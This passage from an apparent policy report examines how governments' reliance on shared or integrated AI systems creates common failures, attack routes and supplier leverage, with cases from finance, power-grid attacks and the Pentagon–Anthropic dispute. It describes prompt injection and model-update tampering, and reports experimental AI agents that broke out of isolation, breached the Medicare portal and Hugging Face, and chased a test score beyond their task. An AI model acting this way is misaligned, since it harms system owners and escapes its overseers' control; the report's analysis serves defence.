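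The loss appears when the algorithm is somewhat better than people, while an algorithm that is almost always right benefits everyone. The assumptions also fail in some plausible cases. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in an example with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using its own equally accurate one. The harm was usually small where Kleinberg and Raghavan quantified it. Welfare fell by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's expected gain fell from 0.552 to 0.551 in one with three firms. They also constructed cases in which welfare turned from positive to negative, by allowing some hires to cost more than they produce.

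In a follow-up, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that if each firm chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is still at least half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources. They call the result "rather reassuring". The bound describes the worst case, so actual losses may be far smaller.

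But the guarantee requires that no hire has a negative value and, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as the sources become more biased, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that there is no guarantee if the bias has no limit. The main worry about a common model in government is a systematic bias that many offices share, and that is where the guarantee is weakest.

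Neither paper applies directly to an office that pays everyone who qualifies, because it does not compete with other offices for claimants. The argument applies better where several bodies choose from one pool. If the tax authority and the customs service use the same risk score to pick companies to inspect, a fraudulent company with a low score escapes both. If each used a separate method, even a less accurate one, the state would have two chances to catch the company.

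### The same person refused everywhere

The same effect that lets the tax fraudster be overlooked twice can get an honest applicant refused everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this effect "outcome homogenisation". A person whom one decision-maker judges wrongly can usually try another, but if all of them use the same model, or different models with similar errors, the second attempt is likely to end the same way.

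Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring by having 20 language models score real CVs against real job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, since all the firms would interview the same quarter.

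The gap between 20% and 75% is more informative than the 0.3%. Varied models gave most applicants a chance somewhere, even though their errors overlapped. The 0.3% is not a sensible target, because firms that choose at random also interview people who cannot do the job, and some of the 20% may have been poor candidates.

The same study also found advantages in a shared model when each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. Applicants the model rated highly received several offers and could choose among them, so those who found work got jobs closer to their preferences. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. Firms did worse, however, because the best applicants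 were less likely to be hired.

These advantages depend on a market in which one person's refusal leaves a place for somebody else. They might apply to school places or public housing, but not to a disability pension, where a wrongful refusal helps no other applicant. A citizen also has no second state to apply to. She can only appeal, which helps little if the appeals office uses the same model to summarise her file.

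### Evidence from finance

Financial regulators have studied shared failures for longer than most, because banks that judge risk the same way can all be wrong about the same loans. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared credit assessment before the 2008 crisis to a single crop vulnerable to an unexpected pest. The assessment methods had converged, and they failed together when the economy changed.

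In a smaller example from August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer model lost heavily over a few days, while the stock market as a whole moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the economists Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, which pushed prices against every other fund that held the same shares and forced some of them to sell too. A common-mode failure can start a cascade, though the two are distinct mechanisms. Here, similar models created the shared weakness, and falling prices turned it into a cascade.

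AI raises both parts of this concern. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk and misprice credit at the same time. It also said that trading systems might take similar positions and worsen a market shock, and that reliance on a few AI providers could let one provider's outage disrupt many firms. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, had listed similar market behaviour and dependence on few providers among its main concerns in 2024. In October 2025 it reported that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage and short of data.

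These are warnings about what could happen. The credit models of the 2000s and the trading models of 2007 were conventional, and neither body reported a financial crisis caused by AI. Unlike public agencies such as welfare and licensing offices, banks trade in the same markets, so similar decisions by banks quickly move the prices they all face.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) extend the idea of systemic risk from finance to AI in general. They distinguish between the risk that many institutions adopt one model that fails and the risk that several models fail together because they were trained on similar data or built in similar ways. They also object to definitions of systemic risk that cover only the most advanced models, because a small, unremarkable model can pose the same danger if enough institutions depend on it. The paper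 classifies these risks but does not estimate how likely the failures are.

### The case for sharing a model

A shared model can still be the better choice, because it may fail less often. Suppose the three agencies use separate methods, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and could all switch to one model with a 0.2% chance. If the separate methods fail independently, switching would cut the chance that at least one agency fails in a given year from about 3% to 0.2%.

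However, every failure would affect all three agencies, so the chance that all of them fail in the same year would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 500. The safer arrangement for the state depends on how much worse three failures at once are than three at different times. The common model is clearly better if the agencies issue fishing licences, park permits and library cards. But separate methods may be worth the extra failures if the agencies run pensions, payments and emergency calls, and each would need to borrow staff from the others in a crisis.

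The hiring simulation gives some support for putting accuracy ahead of variety. Firms hired better people when each used one of five recent models, all from different developers, than when they picked at random from a wider set, even though the recent models shared more errors. A government that chose weaker models for variety could make more bad decisions every day to guard against a rare joint failure.

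A single model is also easier to monitor and fix. One team can test it thoroughly, while 20 agencies with 20 models might each have only a part-time specialist. If someone collects complaints from different offices in one place, they can reveal a common fault sooner. Once the supplier finds the fault, it can correct the model for everyone at once.

In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file 78 minutes after sending it out, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had already crashed could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand over the following days. A supplier that hosts an AI model can replace it more easily, but staff would still have to find and reverse the decisions that the old version had already made.

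## How an attacker could take over an integrated system

A flaw in a shared model can cause harm by accident, and an attacker who finds it first can exploit it deliberately. Bazarkina and Pashentsev, who warned of hostile takeovers in 2019, sorted malicious uses of AI into those already in practice, those possible but not yet used, and those that depended on future research. Seven years later, there is enough evidence to ask which category a takeover belongs in.

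The difficulty depends on what the attacker does after breaking in. Stopping a service is easiest, because the attacker only has to wipe or break something and needs little understanding of how the service works. But staff notice quickly, and a fallback may keep the service going.

Seizing a service means keeping it running for the attacker's purposes while preventing its rightful operators from intervening. This takes far more knowledge than shutting the service down, and the operators can often cut the connection or work the equipment by hand.

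An attacker can instead leave the usual staff in charge and quietly distort some of the decisions. In the imaginary benefits office, a small change to the rule for rejecting claims might cut off 2% of claimants in a few districts. The system would keep working, so no alarm would go off. If someone discovered the change, staff would have to find the wrong decisions among the right ones, and the attacker may have made the wrong ones hard to spot.

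### Routes in

An AI agent reads documents to find out what to do, so an attacker may be able to influence it without logging in to anything. The attacker can plant a false fact in a manual or database that the agent consults. A language model may also mistake text inside a document for an instruction and follow it. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. An older program that only reads the income figure from a form is not vulnerable to prompt injection.

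An attacker can reach more institutions by compromising a supplier. If an attacker tampers with a model or an update before the supplier sends it out, customers install it themselves through a channel they trust. CrowdStrike's faulty file, though an accident, showed how many institutions one update can reach in a morning. Customers who install updates promptly, which is normally good practice, would receive the tampered version first.

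The most familiar way to take over a system is to steal credentials, and AI agents add more credentials worth stealing. For example, an agent that approves benefits claims needs access to the payment system. An intruder with that agent's login could also order payments, and the activity might look like the agent's ordinary work.

An attacker can also exploit the person who is supposed to catch mistakes. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias, so a clerk or engineer may approve a harmful action because the software proposed it. Thapa and colleagues describe another route, "shadow AI", which managers may not know exists. For example, staff who use an unapproved chatbot to diagnose a fault have connected their organisation to a system that nobody has reviewed.

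### The electricity-grid example

The grid scenario described earlier, from Thapa and colleagues, also shows how an attack could avoid the grid's own defences. In the scenario, a vendor supplies an AI assistant that helps staff at a long-distance power transmission company sort incidents, plan maintenance and decide how to run the grid.

An attacker can compromise the system without touching the control room, for example by tampering with a document that the assistant reads or through an update to its model. The operator accepts the assistant's unsafe recommendation because it arrives when the grid is under stress and the operator is short of time, has seen too many alerts and lacks some of the facts.

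No component has to fail at this point. The action may strain neighbouring systems by changing protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects itself, or by changing the assumptions used to decide which power stations run. Engineers looking for the cause may start in the wrong place, because the tampering has also affected what they check first. The vendor and the grid company may not have agreed who is responsible for investigating.

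This attacker distorts decisions without taking control of the grid, and the operators could reverse the action once they understood it. The attacker would also have to produce a recommendation dangerous enough to matter but plausible enough to get past someone who knows the grid well, which is difficult.

### Why integration makes each break-in more valuable

Suppose each of the four systems in the benefits office has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, independent of the others. If the systems are separate, an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching the payment system each year. If a break-in to any of the four opens the other three, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, because the attacker needs to break into only one.

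The chance of losing all four in the same year rises much more, from about 1 in 160,000 to the same 18.5%. These figures are invented and describe the worst case, in which nothing inside the linked system slows an intruder. Internal barriers would bring the risk closer to that of separate systems.

Integration also affects who bothers to attack. A foreign intelligence service might not spend nine months getting into a housing register, but it might if the register gave it access to the tax rolls and the payment system.

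However, a government can also concentrate its defences. If the four systems share one well-guarded gateway with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, each function is safer than it was at 5%, but a break-in would compromise all four at once. The Emirati plan to give federal bodies access to AI agents through a single gateway involves this trade-off.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

The closest historical example of a takeover is the attack on Ukraine's electricity companies on 23 December 2015. Attackers who had stolen staff logins months earlier used the control software of three regional distribution companies to disconnect substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls, which made it harder for customers to report the outage. Lee, Assante and Conway's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016)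 remains a standard account of the attack.

The attackers briefly ran part of the grid. They lost control because crews were able to drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand within several hours.

On 17 December 2016, attackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. Part of the capital lost power for about an hour. The industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would cause physical damage. Neither attack needed a large language model, and in both cases Ukrainian engineers still knew how to operate the grid manually.

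### The attack on Poland's energy system

A broader attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. CERT Polska, one of the country's national teams for responding to computer attacks, compared the sabotage to arson.

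The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local distribution networks, but they kept generating electricity. The attackers had enough access that they might have disrupted generation too. Instead they damaged controllers, which left the network companies, and probably the attackers themselves, unable to operate the farms remotely. The attack was an attempt to stop equipment, and it gave the attackers no lasting control over the grid.

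Basic security had failed in the same way at many sites. Every affected farm had a remote-access device that was exposed to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Much of the damaged equipment still had its default passwords. CERT Polska also had information that companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given an attacker access to several farms. A shared AI model can create the same kind of common-mode weakness, although the equipment here was conventional.

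Several defences worked. At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the data-wiping program. Some of the farms' control computers survived because they had a different administrator password. The network companies typically communicate with farms over simple serial links, so an intruder at a farm was less likely to be able to move into the companies' own systems. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time, according to analyses that CERT Polska cites.

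Detection at the large plant was less satisfactory. Suspicious activity there began in March 2025, nine months before the attack, and included the theft of a database of login credentials in July. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was responsible for the earlier and later activity.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile network that let equipment at different sites communicate more freely than it should have. The operators responded quickly enough to limit the damage to a short outage, and customers did not lose heat.

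CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers were probably backed by a state and had access for several months, but their coordinated attack caused real damage without causing a blackout. A state with worse software defences, or with plant staff who could not respond by hand, might have fared worse.

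### What AI attackers can do in tests

AI could reduce the skilled labour that such an operation needs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The steps run from finding out what is on the network to taking full control of it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Newer models have since appeared, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

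The test network is easier to attack than a defended one. It has no staff trying to expel the intruder, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. In Poland, software that watches for destructive behaviour saved the large plant's data. The simulation shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed in a ministry that monitors its network, though some ministries monitor theirs badly.

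### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had also broken into live systems without being told to. In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was undergoing internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

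Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
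| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours until a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

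The Australian government did not notice the intrusion on its own, and without OpenAI's email it might not have found out for much longer. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government had missed it.

OpenAI's description of what the agent took has changed. In its September email, OpenAI mentioned program files, settings and a small test file that the agent had written to the server, and said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the items retrieved. OpenAI said both times that the agent did not reach patient records.

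Ministers called the impact relatively minor and said the Medicare system itself was not compromised, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems fair on the evidence so far. The portal was an old, standalone service that gave researchers aggregate statistics, and Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the network. The portal's separation from other systems limited the harm. If it had shared a login with the system that pays medical claims, as services in an integrated design often would, the same break-in could have been much more serious.

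The deputy prime minister also said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. However, OpenAI later reported that a public mapping tool at the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales had returned operational logs and configuration details. Agents also used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been available. It found no access to individual crime or medical records in either case.

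### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI discovered the Australian break-in while looking for other victims after a larger incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. A successful attacker there could tamper with models that many other organisations download, and might reach public services this way.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit software weaknesses to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work alone had found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face logins online and shared them with the others. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

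The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the correct answer, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the answer alone would not earn a pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the extra condition they were trying to satisfy. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

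Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its checks of the software it distributes found no problems. OpenAI also reported no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and it connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen logins and learned that it had already done so. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its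 significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

In both cases, an AI agent entered somebody else's systems to complete an assigned task. The attackers in the 2019 scenario were terrorists, and governments usually plan for hostile states and criminals. Governments can deter some of these attackers by threatening prosecution or retaliation, but if the attacker is an agent pursuing a test score, they can threaten only its developer. A government that found such an agent in its power grid during a diplomatic crisis might also blame a rival state before it learned the truth.

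### AI as a defence

Bazarkina and Pashentsev expected that people could turn the same technology into an equally effective defence. Hugging Face's handling of the intrusion gives some support for this. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag the intrusion. Analysts then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which the company estimates took hours instead of the usual days.

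The analysts first tried leading commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, so the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company. A government that relies on an outside provider's model could face the same refusal during an emergency unless it had already arranged access or prepared its own model.

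OpenAI also searched at a scale that people could not manage alone when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, but it found the Medicare break-in almost two months late. AI also cannot help much when the people around it are slow. Hugging Face's intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. In Australia, a warning that described the vulnerability sat in an inbox.

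### Whether an attacker has seized a public AI system

No attacker in these incidents seized an AI system that runs a public service. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland targeted conventional equipment. In Australia, the AI carried out the intrusion, and the portal it entered was an ordinary website. A takeover like the one Bazarkina and Pashentsev described is still hypothetical, although attackers have now demonstrated several of the steps it would need.

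The lack of a known case doesn't mean that no one has taken over such a system. CERT Polska took more than seven months to disclose the attack on the smaller plant, and Australia learned about its break-in from the company that had caused it. An attacker who quietly changed which benefit claims a system approved could be harder to notice than either. There have also been few highly integrated systems to attack. Mira, the closest Emirati example, has not yet opened to the public.

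## How suppliers and foreign governments gain leverage over a dependent state

A supplier has authorized access to a government's systems, so it doesn't have to break in as an attacker would. The company that provides a ministry's only AI model can raise the price, restrict what the ministry does with the model, or stop providing it. A foreign government with legal power over that company can order it to do any of these things, and everyone involved may be acting lawfully.

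### Control of a network's central points

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is the best-known account of this kind of power. Many networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs carry most of the traffic, as in international banking. A government can use a hub against others if it has effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. It can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

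Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange payments abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. In their other case, the internet, American agencies could collect a great deal of data from American companies, but the United States could not cut other countries off in the same way because it lacked comparable institutions for doing so.

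Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives. This makes it hard to measure, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, so there is no outage to count. A ministry that fears losing its cloud provider might give way in an unrelated trade dispute without anyone outside the talks knowing why.

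### From chips to support staff

An AI system depends on suppliers at several layers, and a cut-off takes effect at a different speed in each.

| Layer | What happens if supply stops | When the customer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing machines keep running, but the customer cannot expand or replace them | After months or years |
| Cloud | Everything hosted there stops, and data may be out of reach | At once |
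| Model | A model on the supplier's servers stops, but a copy on the customer's own servers keeps running | At once, or when the copy becomes outdated |
| Updates | The model still works, but known flaws stay unfixed | After weeks or months |
| Support staff | Faults take longer to repair | At the next serious fault |

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days.

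The cloud layer also allows surveillance. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, although he said this had not happened.

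Integration makes a cut-off more harmful and a supplier harder to leave. If the imaginary benefits office uses one model for benefits, tax, identity and payments, a replacement has to work in all four functions and in every hand-off between them. Four functions have up to six such links and ten have up to 45, so the work of switching can grow faster than the number of functions. This is one source of vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is slow or costly to replace.

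### Why suppliers withdraw

A supplier may withdraw for commercial, political, legal or safety reasons, and the reason largely determines what the customer can do about it.

Money or a court can often settle a commercial dispute. After the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many, it stopped selling permanent licences and raised prices. The Dutch agency that runs the country's main roads and waterways wanted to stop using VMware but needed support while it switched. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to provide that support for up to two years.

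A customer that loses service for political reasons may have to make a concession unrelated to software to restore it. When the reason is legal, such as a sanction, the supplier may have no choice, so the customer has to persuade a government. A withdrawal for safety reasons ends when the supplier or a regulator is satisfied that the product is safe, and it can affect every customer at once, including those on good terms with the supplier.

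These reasons often overlap, and the parties may disagree about which one applies. That happened in the dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude was then the only advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake to be "solely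 reliant on one model", whichever company made it.

Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed work that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

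The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses the military could make of a product. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

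In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot be certain what it will be able to do if a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that the law alone set too weak a limit on a new technology. The two sides disagree about whether a stricter limit should be set by elected institutions, which may be slow, or by an unelected company.

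On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as a danger in one case and as indispensable in the other.

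Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March. Toropin (2026), for the Associated Press, called it unprecedented. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

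Anthropic and the American government each had some leverage over the other. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. According to press accounts summarised by McNamee, the American military used Claude in that campaign as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify and rank targets. But only the American government could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, so a foreign ministry that relied on Claude would have had little to bargain with.

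### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

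On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

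The courts drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on reports that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The court thought these reports made it reasonable to fear a refusal in combat. The California order describes the same incidents as minor. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use, but Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it.

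The California case also produced evidence about the model layer. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. It backed away from that claim because Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a deployed copy, or read what the military typed into it. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability in theory to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If a government runs its own copy of a model, the supplier's leverage therefore comes mostly from its control over the next version.

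At a hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than similar models. Unpredictability would therefore count equally against Claude's replacements, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on how far the Pentagon can trust the company.

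Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California injunction still blocked the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three earlier cases it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

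The ruling may let the government use the law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. That would strengthen the state against its suppliers, but it might also deter companies from warning that their products are unsafe for particular uses.

Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but the designation has not ruined it. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described broader limits than the two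 the California court recorded.

### How long it took to remove Claude

Some civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Staff who used Claude mainly as a chatbot may have had to do little more than learn to use another one.

In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would need more than a month just to start moving off the AI tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but reworking everything built around the old one was hard.

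Users also have to adapt to a new model. Analysts learn which questions a model handles well and which answers to check, and some of that knowledge doesn't carry over to its replacement. One official told Vincent that working with AI is "a different skill", and that he had ordered his team to run every product through it at least once, partly to force them to learn. Thousands of analysts may need months to learn when to distrust a new model, even if a technician can install it in a day.

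The six-month deadline passed at the end of August. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products only some eight months after the designation. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, and described it as part of Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, and neither side has published records that would settle the question.

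Michael says the change has gone well, and that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. The public accounts describe delay and extra work but no failed operation. However, the old model kept working for months, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with the move. A sudden cut-off in the first week of the war would have been a harder test.

Contractors' trade associations told the California court of cancelled contracts and disrupted work, and said some members would have to redesign products that contained Claude. But contractors that already bought from several vendors expected little effect, because they could move work to another model they already had. Buying from a second vendor therefore protects better against a supplier's leverage than against errors, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

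### What customers lost in other withdrawals

The Pentagon, as the customer, ended the relationship with its supplier. Sanctions can also force a supplier to cut off a customer, although the known losses have been smaller than early reports suggested.

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. That May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected but did not make clear who had done it. The court as a whole kept its service, but the prospect of a wider cut-off led it to decide later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German government-owned company.

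The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. A few days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara said this also cut it off from its own data, although it had paid for its licences and neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored the service after about a week. The refinery kept running but reduced output that summer, which press reports attributed to difficulties with shipping and sales. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the EU had reached an Indian company through an American supplier that also had to obey European law.

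Microsoft also applied its own rules to part of a state in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere in August, so it probably lost little. The Pentagon had feared a similar withdrawal by a supplier, but in this case the customer had several weeks' warning.

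Withdrawals for regulatory reasons can be just as sudden. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to bypass the block. Their later study of over 36,000 programmers found mixed effects, and less experienced programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT. These programmers could still write code themselves, but an office that had handed its approvals to an AI agent might take longer than two days to recover.

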